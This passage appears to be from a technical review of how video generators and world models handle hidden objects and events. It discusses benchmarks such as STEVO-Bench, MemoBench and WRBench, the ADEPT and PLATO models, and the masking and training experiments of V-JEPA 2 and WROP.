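The hidden balls in the tests so far rolled on, sat still or vanished, but many hidden things change state. If someone holds a cereal box in front of a cup that is being filled, the water keeps rising behind the box. A model that copies its last clear view will show the cup correctly but get the water level wrong. So a model can treat an object as still existing while stopping the event it was part of.

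Researchers have tested whether models keep hidden events going mainly on video generators. The tester gives the generator a first image and a text prompt that describes a process starting, being hidden for a while and then being revealed. The process can be hidden by an object blocking the view, by the lights going out, or by the camera turning away and back. Because the generator produces the whole clip, there is no filmed ending to compare with its predictions, so the tester judges whether the process continued while it was hidden.

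This gives the tester less control than a rendered scene does. A generator may leave out the cereal box or not move the camera, and then the clip is not evidence for or against hidden state.

### What happens behind the cardboard

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, March 2026) introduced STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks of this kind. For example, a fuse burns down, a robot arm drops a tennis ball, rain fills a glass bowl, a wine glass falls off a table, a hand flips a switch while the lamp is out of view, or a silkworm eats a leaf. These examples come from the benchmark's six categories, which range from slow continuous processes to the expected behavior of people and animals.

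General-purpose generators are given a text prompt in which, for example, someone holds up a piece of cardboard or turns off the lights. Camera-controlled models are also given a camera path that turns away and comes back, such as 30 steps right and then 30 steps left.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a multimodal language model from Google, then judges each clip on five points. Two are control checks:

- Observation: the main object goes completely out of view for a sustained time while the process is under way.
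- Action: the event that starts the process happens and takes effect.

The other three concern the process itself:

- Progress: the process moves on while it is hidden. The judge first writes down what should change, and three runs must all agree that it did.
- Physics: nothing clearly impossible happens. A process that merely stops doesn't count as a violation here.
- Coherence: nothing vanishes, jumps or appears without a cause, and the scene doesn't cut or reset.

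A clip succeeds only if it passes all five. The table gives the results in percent, with the camera-controlled models in the last four rows.

| Model | Observation | Progress | Physics | Coherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
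| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 84.7 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 55.4 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-World | 35.6 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | 90.6 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

Video generators struggle mainly to keep events progressing while they are out of view. In one Veo 3 clip, an air mattress with an open valve stops deflating when the lights go out. In another, described in the *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* blog post, a cereal box passes in front of a cup that someone is filling, and the cup is empty afterwards. A single clip like this is weak evidence, because the person could have stopped pouring while hidden by the box. But hidden interruptions can't explain most of the clips, and one is unlikely for a mattress with an open valve.

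Ma and colleagues ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro with nothing hidden to check that the generators can draw these processes. Averaged over the two models, the process progressed in 84.6% of clips when fully visible and 17.4% when hidden, and the success rate fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. Dividing the success rate by the progress rate gives about 55% in the visible case and 71% in the hidden one. So when a hidden process does progress, the rest of the clip is no worse than when the process is visible.

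### Which clips count?

The 12.4% doesn't match the table above, where Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro average 8.4%. Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the two figures probably have different denominators.

By the paper's description, clips that fail a control check are left out of the scoring, but its table seems to count them as failures. CogVideoX 1.5 hid the process in only 22.2% of its clips, which is at most 50 clips at one per task. One success among those would be at least 2%, but the reported success rate is 0.5%, which fits one success among all its clips. The 12.4% figure, however, seems to cover only clips that passed. For the table and the 12.4% figure to agree, about 68% of Veo 3's and Sora 2 Pro's clips must have passed both control checks, and the separate pass rates allow anything from 60% to 75%.

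If this is right, the headline figures slightly understate how well the two closed models do, and the open models score low partly because they never generated the cardboard. The open models' success rates shouldn't count as measurements of hidden state.

Some of the zeros in the last four rows are also stronger evidence than others. GEN3C nearly always turned the camera away, and no process ever progressed, so its zero is strong evidence. LingBot-World's percentages are all consistent with a total of 59 clips, which would mean that only 21 hid the object. A model as good as Veo 3 would fail all 21 perhaps 6–9% of the time.

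### Scenes that freeze when the camera turns

Camera-controlled models can generate a moving scene or a moving camera, but seldom both together. When the camera moves, they tend to hold the scene still, so a ball that should drop or a wave that should advance stays where it was. In other cases, the scene changes but the camera barely moves or stays still. When Genie 3 generated a rocket launch, it tilted the camera slightly up after the rocket instead of turning right as instructed. LingBot-World kept the camera still while food dye spread through water.

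Ma and colleagues suspect that the freezing comes from the training data. Developers render videos of static scenes to get varied camera paths, so most of the camera movement in the data occurs while nothing else is happening. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it. If it is right, the freezing is learned rather than a limit of the method, and other data might change it.

A memory module didn't solve the problem in the one case Ma and colleagues examined. VMem stores earlier views and retrieves them when the camera comes back, and it reproduced the first frame almost exactly, with the ball still at the top of its slope. That frame matches the earlier observation but not the state the world should have reached by then. The evidence is thin because VMem's clips had such severe artefacts during the turn that Ma and colleagues inspected examples instead of scoring it. They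 did the same for AETHER, another camera-controlled model, which takes in only 41 frames and lost the object altogether.

### Coming back, and coming back changed

An object that leaves the frame can fail to return, or it can return in the same state as when it was last visible. Two benchmarks from June 2026 measure these outcomes.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memobench*, collected 360 reference clips in which the camera turns away from a changing object and then returns. They rendered 196 of them in a game engine and filmed 164 real processes, such as someone pouring powder. Ten generators received the first frame, a text and, if they could use one, the camera path. A segmentation model, which outlines the objects named in a text, then looked for the object in each of the $n$ frames after its return. The reappearance score is

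$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{detected}} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the segmentation model's confidence in frame $i$. If it finds the object in half of the frames with a confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.4.

HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest, at 0.582, and most generators scored between 0.25 and 0.4. LTX-Video's 0.330 is misleading because its camera hardly moves and the object never leaves the picture. For the same reason, LTX-Video came first when a language model answered questions about memory for each clip, with 57.0% against HunyuanWorldPlay's 55.6%. A benchmark that used those answers without a control check would have ranked LTX-Video above every model whose object does leave the picture.

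The reappearance score also ignores the object's state, so a cup that comes back as full as before can get full marks even if its level should have changed. This may explain why HunyuanWorldPlay leads on this score but never continued a hidden process on STEVO-Bench, where it was also the most coherent model. Bringing back the old scene helps reappearance and coherence but hurts progress. Even a static scene is hard to preserve, however. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) cites MBench, a memory benchmark with fourteen models, as showing that scenes don't return to the same 3D layout after the camera leaves and comes back.

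*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called WRBench to test whether events continue out of view. The benchmark covers 23 models and 9,600 videos. In one scene, a cat sits on a bedroom floor and the text says that it jumps onto the bed. The camera turns away and back, and the cat should now be on the bed. The paper's project page shows one model's video where this happens, and another's where the cat moves with the camera and never leaves the picture.

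One language model first decides whether the target went out of view and came back clearly enough to judge. That was true of 2,073 videos, or about a fifth. A second model then answers yes-or-no questions about the returned target. Some describe the right outcome ($Q^+$) and others a wrong one ($Q^-$), and the score is the average

$$M = \frac{1}{|Q^+| + |Q^-|}\left(\sum_{q \in Q^+} p_{\text{yes}}(q) + \sum_{q \in Q^-} \bigl(1 - p_{\text{yes}}(q)\bigr)\right)$$

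where $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the second model gives to "yes". A judge with no idea would produce 0.5, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the targets came back in the right state. The table shows a selection of models.

| Model | Target returns (%) | State while visible | State after return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 73.0 | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3 | 0.668 | 0.664 |
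| HyDRA | 33.2 | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14B | 18.2 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3B | 13.8 | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| LingBot-World Act | 6.4 | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.759 | 0.642 |

How often the target returns depends mostly on the model's input. GEN3C works from a 3D record of the scene and InSpatio from a source video, so both can put the object back where it was. Hailuo gets its camera instructions only as text, and it usually keeps the object in the picture. The state score after the return varies much less and has little to do with the return rate. Reversing the direction of the camera turn raised the share of returning targets from 13% to 40% but changed the state score by less than 0.01.

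WRBench's scores don't quite establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that generators preserve what they show and lose what happens out of view. For 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher after the target returns than while it is visible. The two scores cover different sets of clips, so the difference isn't evidence that hiding an event helps. Still, WRBench lacks the clear drop that STEVO-Bench found by running the same tasks with and without occlusion. WRBench better supports the claim that bringing an object back and bringing it back in the right state are separate abilities.

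### Bigger models and folded towels

In the two comparisons of model size that WRBench allows, the larger model brought more targets back but had a lower state score. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters in Wan-Fun 2.1 raised the share of returning targets from 13.8% to 18.2% and lowered the state score from 0.657 to 0.621. In Wan-Fun 2.2, the state score fell from 0.664 to 0.649 with the larger model.

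These drops are small. With 500 clips per model, the first comparison is between about 69 returning targets and 91, and they come from different clips. That is too little evidence to conclude that larger models are worse at this. The results, which come from a single family of models, also give no sign that size alone makes a generator continue events it doesn't show.

The kind of event made a clearer difference. Lu and colleagues separately varied whether an object moved to another place and whether it changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. A move raised the returned-state score by 0.038, and a change in place lowered it by 0.068. They suggest that a move gives the model a new position relative to a fixed scene, while a fold gives it only the object's altered shape. GEN3C, whose 3D record describes the scene before the event, scored 0.711 on moves and 0.559 on changes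 in place.

Part of this difficulty arises before the object goes out of view. Changes in place also lowered the score for the object's position by 0.114 while it was still visible, more than any of the drops after it came back into view.

### Can a language model judge the reveal?

All three benchmarks rely at least partly on a language model to judge the ending. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge only rates whether a reappearance looks natural and can't verify where the object went while it was out of view. Language models also lose track of hidden objects. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 could follow a ball under one of several identical cups through 5 swaps, but was right only 34% of the time after 16.

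The objection is strongest for scenes where several things move at once. In most STEVO-Bench tasks, the judge can compare what is visible before and after the occlusion without working out a hidden path. For example, it compares the water level before the cardboard blocks the view with the level afterward, and the expected direction of change is obvious. Chen and colleagues also compare the generated frames with the reference clip, so they don't depend on the language model alone.

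Each team used a different method to check its judge against people. For STEVO-Bench, three crowdworkers labelled 180 generated clips. On progress, the judge agreed with an individual worker 79.5% of the time, and the workers agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. Both figures overstate how reliable the raters are, because progress is rare and two raters who usually answer "no" will usually agree. When the clips a person marked "yes" and those marked "no" are given equal weight as groups, agreement drops to 64.4% for the judge and 62.3% between the workers, compared with 50% for guessing.

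A rate such as 8.7% is therefore approximate. The fall in progress from 84.6% to 17.4% is harder to attribute to judge error, because random errors made in the same proportion in both conditions would bring the two rates closer together. Judge error could create such a gap only if the judge were stricter about hidden processes. This is possible, since the judge has to infer the change from two separate views, and one dissenting run out of three is enough for a "no". A human check of the visible and hidden clips separately would show whether this happens.

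The calibration of WRBench is larger, with 2,547 human verdicts on 1,156 pairs of videos. People said which of two clips did better on one point, and Lu and colleagues compared their verdicts with the difference in the automatic scores. For the state after a return, the rank correlation was 0.66, and the automatic scores clearly favored the opposite clip in only 8 of 136 pairs. This is good evidence that the scores are not just noise, but the comparisons show only which clip is better. An automatic judge that marked every clip too harshly could agree with people just as often, so the calibration supports the comparisons between models more than it supports the claim that all of them fail.

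MemoBench has the highest agreement between people and the judge, at 92.9%, but this figure is the least relevant because Chen and colleagues measured it on the reference clips, where the process goes as it should. They removed questions that let known failures pass, but the figure still doesn't show how often the judge catches a wrong ending in a generated clip.

### Missing state or poor prompt-following?

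A generator could also fail because it follows text badly. The prompt for a hidden process describes an event, a piece of cardboard that hides it, the cardboard's removal and the result, all within a few seconds. A model that misses one of these instructions might show a cup that never fills, even if it could have predicted the water level correctly.

The control checks remove some of these cases, and the visible clips show that Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro can usually draw the process. But the visible version also has a shorter prompt. A better control would hold the cardboard next to the cup, where it hides nothing, as Baillargeon and colleagues did when they put the box to one side of the screen. If the water still stopped rising, the extra instruction would be the cause.

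*State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much prompt-following could matter. It tests some generators that were also on STEVO-Bench, such as Wan 2.2, and some newer ones. It uses 50 pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair share a first image and an action but need different endings. For example, a player tries to open a locked chest, which should open only if the player has a key. No frame shows the key, but the prompt says whether the player has one. Because the model is given the hidden fact and only has to apply the rule and draw the result, this isn't a test of occlusion.

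The two best of eleven generators each got both endings right in 32% of pairs. One of them, MiniMax-H3, drew the right ending in 66% of single clips, so it would have got about 44% of pairs right if its successes in the two clips of a pair were independent. It did worse because it usually drew the same ending for both clips, whether or not there was a key. It got 64% of pairs right when the prompt also spelled out the ending, and 92% when a separate program kept track of the facts, worked out the outcome and wrote the instructions for the unchanged generator.

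Even a generator that is given the intended ending of a scene fails in about a third of pairs, so a wrong ending doesn't by itself prove that the model lost information about the scene. A generator may also encode more about a scene than its clip shows, as the probes of diffusion models suggested. The opposite error is possible on WRBench. Its text describes the cat jumping onto the bed, so a model can pass by drawing what the text describes, without having continued the event out of view.

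A shell game avoids much of this. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether a video model's internal state retains the arrangement through a series of swaps. Suppose the ball starts under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right ones, so the ball ends up on the right. The text doesn't need to include the ball's position, and a model that copies the last view of the ball will place it on the left. The tester can work out the answer from the swaps, without asking a judge whether the ending looks natural.

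## What makes a model keep hidden objects?

To keep a hidden object, a model must store a record of it and update that record without seeing the object. Designers can build this in by giving the model a list of objects that doesn't depend on what is visible. They can also train a general video model on examples where remembering a hidden object lowers its error, or add a memory that persists when the camera points elsewhere.

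### A list of objects and a physics engine

ADEPT is the clearest example of a model with built-in objects. Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, designed it to react to impossible events as people do. It keeps a set of guesses about which objects are in the scene and what each one is doing, and it goes through four steps for every frame:

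1. Find the visible objects. One neural network outlines each object, and another estimates its type, size, location, velocity and rotation. ADEPT reduces every shape to either a large thin slab, which is usually a screen, or an ellipsoid. This lets it handle objects it has never seen, but it loses the details that tell one object from another.
2. Move the scene forward. A physics engine with some randomness predicts the next state of every object, visible or hidden. ADEPT does this for many complete guesses about the scene, called particles.
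3. Compare each particle with the new frame. A particle gains weight if the outlines of its objects overlap well with those in the frame. ADEPT allows for occlusion, so a particle isn't penalised for a ball that would be out of sight behind the screen.
4. Draw a new set of particles, with the heavier ones more likely to be copied.

This method, a particle filter, approximates the two belief equations in the first section. The second step moves the belief forward, and the third corrects it with the new frame. ADEPT's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the particles together gave to what it observed:

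$$\text{surprise}_t = -\log \sum_{m} w^{(m)}\, P(o_t \mid s_t^{(m)})$$

Here $s_t^{(m)}$ is the scene represented by particle $m$, $w^{(m)}$ is the particle's weight, and $o_t$ is the list of objects found in the frame. The score for a whole video is the surprise at its most surprising moment.

Objects never vanish in an ordinary physics engine. If a ball vanished in a video, every particle would still contain it, and none would fit the later frames. Smith and colleagues therefore give objects in a particle a very low probability of appearing, disappearing or changing velocity without a physical cause.

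Suppose, with invented numbers, that ADEPT has 100 equally weighted particles. In 98 of them the ball rolls out from behind the screen, and in the other two it has disappeared. A frame has a probability of 0.9 under a particle that fits it and 0.01 under one that doesn't. If the ball comes out, the total probability is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.88, and the surprise is 0.13. If it doesn't, the total is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.028, and the surprise is 3.6. ADEPT registers the violation through this higher surprise, and its belief also changes, because the two particles without a ball now hold about 65% of the weight.

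### How ADEPT compares with people

Only ADEPT's perception needs training. Smith and colleagues trained it on 1,000 random videos of moving objects, with no collisions or impossible events. They tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos based on infant experiments, using objects that were not in the training set. The table shows how often each model gave the impossible video a higher surprise score than a matched possible one, where guessing would give 0.50. The encoder-decoder and the GAN predict the outlines of objects, and both use network designs from Riochet and colleagues' work on IntPhys. The LSTM is a network that carries a memory from frame to frame.

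| Impossible event | Encoder-decoder | GAN | LSTM | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears from behind a screen | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Object vanishes behind a screen | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Screen swings through an object and back | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The same, ending after the first swing | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Object gets from one screen to another without crossing the gap | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
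| Object crosses the gap, then turns out to be two | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Object passes behind a screen too quickly | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Object ends up beyond a solid wall | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

ADEPT is the only model that beats chance in all eight scenarios. The vanishing object is the plainest test of permanence, and the other three models score at chance on it. The LSTM's result shows that memory isn't enough if training doesn't lead the network to store the right information. But all three networks were small and learned from little video, so the table doesn't show that a network needs built-in object representations.

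The GAN's high scores on the swinging screen may have little to do with the hidden object. In the possible versions, the screen stops when it touches the object, so it swings farther in the impossible versions. A condition without a box, like Baillargeon's, would show whether the GAN predicts larger swings less accurately, but this set doesn't include one.

Sixty people also rated how surprising they found 64 of the clips, on a scale from 0 to 100. In six of the eight scenarios, ADEPT separated impossible from possible events about as well as people did. It differed substantially from them on objects that appeared from nowhere and objects that passed through a wall. On these clips, none of the other models beat chance in more than half of the scenarios.

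When ADEPT made mistakes on the wall and the swinging screen, it had not forgotten the object. In one clip, an object should have stopped to the left of a wall but turned up on the right. ADEPT located it correctly, but its comparison of the expected and observed positions didn't account for the wall between them. Because the positions were close together, it treated the difference as a small error in perception and kept the object on the left. In another clip, it misjudged how far the screen had turned and placed the object underneath, where there was no longer room for it.

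On the permanence scenes of IntPhys, ADEPT scored 0.73 after Smith and colleagues retrained its perception on the new textures, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the other networks. V-JEPA, which has no built-in representation of objects, later picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. The scoring rules differ, so these results are only roughly comparable. Still, a list of objects is useful only if perception identifies them correctly, and V-JEPA learned its perception from far more video.

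### Which part should the model learn?

ADEPT learns perception but uses a ready-made physics engine. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) introduces PLATO, which roughly reverses this division. Its dataset supplies the correct outline of every object in every frame. PLATO compresses each outlined object into a code, a short list of numbers, and collects the codes in a buffer that follows each object over time. It then learns physics from these codes.

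Piloto and colleagues found that PLATO's success depended critically on representing objects separately. This is good evidence that representing objects separately makes physics easier to learn from a given dataset, but weaker evidence about what a system with a camera could do, because PLATO doesn't have to find the objects itself. Riochet and colleagues' later IntPhys system didn't have to find them either.

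Other researchers have trained object-level models to deal with occlusion. Xie and Alanwar describe OPNet as a tracker trained to follow an object through full occlusion, and Loci-Looped as a model that stores each object's identity in its own slot. TCOW tests tracking through containers and behind other objects, in both synthetic and real video. In its results, video transformers fell far short of object permanence. So even training for the task doesn't guarantee success when the container moves or the footage is real.

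### What a mask rewards

A general video model has no list of objects, so it will retain a hidden ball only if doing so helps with its training task. For V-JEPA 2, that task is to fill in missing parts of a clip. Xie and Alanwar trained it further with three kinds of mask, each of which leaves different clues:

- A tube mask hides the same block of the picture in every frame. V-JEPA 2's original training used masks of this kind. The predictor can often fill the block from its surroundings at the same moment, but a ball that has rolled into the block can only be predicted from its approach.
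- A temporally partial mask leaves the block visible at first and hides it from a random moment to the end of the clip. If most things stay where they are, copying the last view of the block works well.
- A causal mask hides the whole picture after a random frame, so the predictor has only the past to go on.

V-JEPA's developers chose masks that last for the whole clip because shorter ones made the task easier and the learned features less useful. In their tests, causal masks lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on Something-Something v2, an action-recognition test. A mask suited to learning about hidden objects could therefore make the model worse at other tasks.

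The kind of mask mattered less than one might expect from this list. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor of ViT-H, the middle of the three V-JEPA 2 sizes, for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes, using one kind of mask at a time. The table shows P(present), the share of test scenes in which the prediction for the hidden region was closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it.

| Training masks | 0.27 s | 0.80 s | 1.33 s | 1.60 s |
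|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tube | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Temporally partial | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Causal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

After training with any of the three masks, the predictor keeps a moving ball for 1.3 to 1.6 seconds and a stationary ball for the whole test. This is probably because a ball in these scenes always keeps rolling after it enters a hidden block, so every mask rewards the predictor for continuing the motion.

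However, the training and test scenes came from the same renderer, so the predictor may partly have learned what these scenes look like. Xie and Alanwar tested this with three further training sets, all using a mixture of masks. Objects moved normally in one set, and nothing moved in another. In the third, the renderer put every object in a new random position in each frame, so the predictor had nothing to track.

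| Training scenes | Moving ball, 0.53 s | Moving ball, 1.07 s | Moving ball, 1.60 s | Stationary ball, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal motion | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Nothing moves | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Random positions | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.88–1.00 |

A predictor trained on objects with random positions does as well on the stationary ball as one trained on objects that stay put, so the stationary result isn't evidence that training taught persistence. It could come from familiarity with the renderer and a tendency to copy the last view. Training on normal motion gives a clear advantage on the moving ball after the first half second, so some of that improvement seems to come from learning how objects move.

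### Leaving an object behind or moving it on

Natural video avoids the problem of a shared renderer, and with it, different training choices led to different behavior. In one run, Xie and Alanwar trained the ViT-H predictor for 20,000 steps on 59,000 clips of people handling objects and of robot arms. Half of the masks were temporally partial, and the rest were causal or tube masks. After this training, P(present) for a moving ball stayed above 0.5 for 1.1 seconds, and the predictor kept a stationary ball until the end of the test.

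In the three-way comparison (ball moving, stopped or gone), 77% of the predictor's outputs after 0.8 seconds were closest to the stopped ball and only 18% to the moving one. The predictor had learned to keep the ball in place, like the copying predictor in the first section, although the earlier scores alone would suggest that it had learned to track. Keeping objects in place is a reasonable default in a kitchen, where a cup hidden by somebody's arm is usually still in the same place afterwards.

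Other runs continued training both the encoder and the predictor of the smaller ViT-L for 16,000 steps. Three used only tube masks, and one used a mixture that included temporally partial masks and a small share of synthetic boxes. The last column shows which world the predictions were closest to after 0.8 seconds.

| Training of ViT-L | Moving ball, 0.80 s | Moving ball, 1.33 s | Stationary ball, 1.07 s | Moving / stopped / gone |
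|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.97 |
| Tube masks, handling video, first run | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.37 / 0.18 |
| Tube masks, handling video, second run | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.27 / 0.57 / 0.17 |
| Tube masks, internet-style video | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.17 / 0.12 |
| Mixture of masks, handling video | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.82 / 0.08 |

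With tube masks, the predictor still represents a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after it disappears. But it clearly continues the ball's motion only in the run with internet-style video. The two runs with handling video used the same recipe, but the second more often left the ball where it had disappeared. Each figure comes from 60 test scenes, so part of that difference could be chance.

None of the four runs produced a predictor that handles both stationary and rolling balls while they are hidden. The predictors trained with tube masks mostly lose a stationary ball, while the one trained with the mixture keeps it but fails to move a rolling ball along. An agent in a real room would need both abilities, because some hidden objects stay still and others keep moving.

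These runs show that V-JEPA can keep hidden objects while learning by predicting features, but they don't explain why the released model lost them, since it had already trained with tube masks. Xie and Alanwar's training also differed in clip length, how much of the picture was missing, the number of clips and the starting point. They haven't changed these one at a time, so any of them could be responsible. Even the best run doesn't reach the 3 seconds that the ball in the first section spends behind its screen.

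### Three thousand steps with a box

The predictor did not learn about containers from any of the three kinds of mask. After training on rendered scenes without masks over boxes, it predicted a ball in a box that had been closed for half a second in at most 18% of cases. Xie and Alanwar then trained on rendered scenes in which a ball rolled into a box, missed it, left the frame or never appeared. In most of the training batches, the mask covered the inside of the box after it opened, so the predictor had to predict the box's contents.

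The training updated only ViT-H's predictor and left its encoder unchanged. It ran for 3,000 steps of 12 short clips each (36,000 clips in total) and took less than an hour on one GPU. For a moving box, P(present) after 0.53 seconds rose from 0.05 before training to 1.00 afterward, and P(present) after 2.93 seconds rose from 0.00 to 1.00. P(present) stayed at 0.00 when the box had never held a ball or when the ball had left the frame.

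The predictor probably trained so quickly because it only had to learn to use information that the encoder already supplied. Training on the renderer's output explains this result less easily than it explains the stationary ball, because the predictors trained on normal, motionless or randomly placed objects had also been trained on that output and still lost track of the ball in the box.

The result could still be narrow. The training and test boxes were rigid rectangles from the same program. Xie and Alanwar varied the setting only by putting natural video behind the box, and P(present) then fell from 0.97 after half a second to 0.85 after three seconds. They describe what the predictor learned as a prior about containers, but they haven't tested it with another renderer or with filmed boxes. They also haven't measured how the training affects performance on other tasks.

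### A coin in a closed hand

A hand is a harder container because it changes shape and because V-JEPA 2's encoder itself loses information about the coin once the fingers close. Xie and Alanwar trained the model on hands using the same kind of clips they had used to test the encoder. They masked the hand from the moment it reopened, so the model had to predict whether the coin would be there.

The first training set had two versions of each event. In one, the coin lay in the palm when the hand closed and was there when it opened. In the other, there was never a coin. The predictor told these two apart fairly well, but it failed on a third version in which the coin disappeared from the palm 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. It predicted a coin every time, because it had learned that a hand that held a coin would reveal one when it opened, which was always true in the training clips.

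The table shows P(present) at each stage of development, for hands that stayed closed for at most 0.6 seconds.

| Training | Coin in hand | Coin removed first | Never a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only, two versions | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoder too, two versions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoder too, three versions | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| The same, with synthetic boxes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

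Training the encoder helped the model retain the coin but did not correct the false rule. Adding the removed coin to the training clips made the rule unreliable, and the error fell from 1.00 to 0.33. It reached 0.00 only when Xie and Alanwar also mixed in the synthetic boxes. Those scenes include balls that miss the box or leave the frame, which may have given the model more evidence that a visible object doesn't always end up inside.

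The test had only eight events, and only three of them had a version with the coin removed, so 0.33 is one mistake in three. Xie and Alanwar repeated the final recipe in two runs, and both again gave 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 on these events. The runs also did well on four events from two people whose videos were not in the training set. On 39 events from filmed magic tricks, P(present) was 0.56 with the coin in the hand, about 0.40 after its removal and 0.26 without a coin, so the skill only partly carried over to different footage.

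More generally, training clips can reward a model for learning a false rule, such as noticing that an object was present, when the designer wanted it to track where the object went. The clips can distinguish the false rule from the intended one only if they include cases where the two rules give different answers. This training also lowered the model's IntPhys score to below chance, which suggests that it damaged some other ability.

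### Training a video generator on 150 kinds of scene

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, applied the same idea to a video generator on a much larger scale. Their project, WROP, consists of 150 programs that each render one kind of event with varying lighting, colours and objects. Ninety of the programs concern permanence and the other sixty concern solidity, with three families of scene for each:

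- Permanence: an object passes behind something, a screen passes in front of objects that stay still, or a container hides an object and sometimes moves.
- Solidity: an object meets a barrier with a hole that may be too small for it, an object loses its support, or objects collide.

Each clip lasts 5 seconds. The model receives the first half and has to generate the second, in which the important event takes place. Zhang and colleagues trained Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, on 1.5 million of these clips without changing its architecture, and called the result PWM-WROP.

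They then gave 300 test scenes to PWM-WROP and thirteen other models. Twenty people saw pairs of results without knowing which models had made them, and chose the better one or called it a tie. They judged three things together: whether the clip matched the text, whether its motion looked natural, and whether objects persisted. Zhang and colleagues turned 361 of these judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the expected score of model A against model B is

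$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and a tie counts as half a win. The table shows the top four models and the other three that, like PWM-WROP, continue a clip from where it stops.

| Rank | Model | How it uses the first half | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Wan 3.0 Prime | as a reference | 1724 | 1629–1865 |
| 1= | MiniMax H3 | as a reference | 1724 | 1645–1838 |
| 3 | PWM-WROP | continues it | 1680 | 1604–1782 |
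| 4 | Seedance 2.5 | as a reference | 1650 | 1554–1752 |
| 9 | Grok Imagine | continues it | 1457 | 1363–1555 |
| 10 | LTX-2.3 Extend | continues it | 1453 | 1364–1546 |
| 14 | MAGI-1 24B | continues it | 1248 | 1137–1316 |

PWM-WROP ranks third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip. By the formula, it should score about 78% against Grok Imagine and 44% against either of the leaders. The intervals of the top four overlap widely, so their order is uncertain. PWM-WROP's result is still impressive for a model that outputs only 320 by 192 pixels.

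One of the test scenes has three identical cups on a turntable, with a ball under the front cup. After half a turn, PWM-WROP lifted the cup now at the back and showed the ball there. Seedance 2.5 generated the turn correctly but then lifted the front cup and put the ball there, keeping it in the same place in the picture instead of moving it with its cup. This is a single example that Zhang and colleagues chose, but it shows that a model has to update a hidden object's position when its container moves.

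The ranking doesn't show how much the training helped, because the fourteen models don't include Cosmos3-Nano before the training. A larger relative, Cosmos3 Super, came eleventh, but it was one of seven models that worked in a mode that redraws the given clip. Zhang and colleagues point out that these models can't show what happens after the important event because they repaint the period before it, so their low ratings are weak evidence about permanence.

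The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips. PWM-WROP had trained on 10,000 versions of every kind of event in the test, and the other models had trained on none. PWM-WROP could have learned how each of the 150 events ends without learning a rule that applies to new events. Keeping some programs, or ideally a whole family of them, out of the training set would have tested this.

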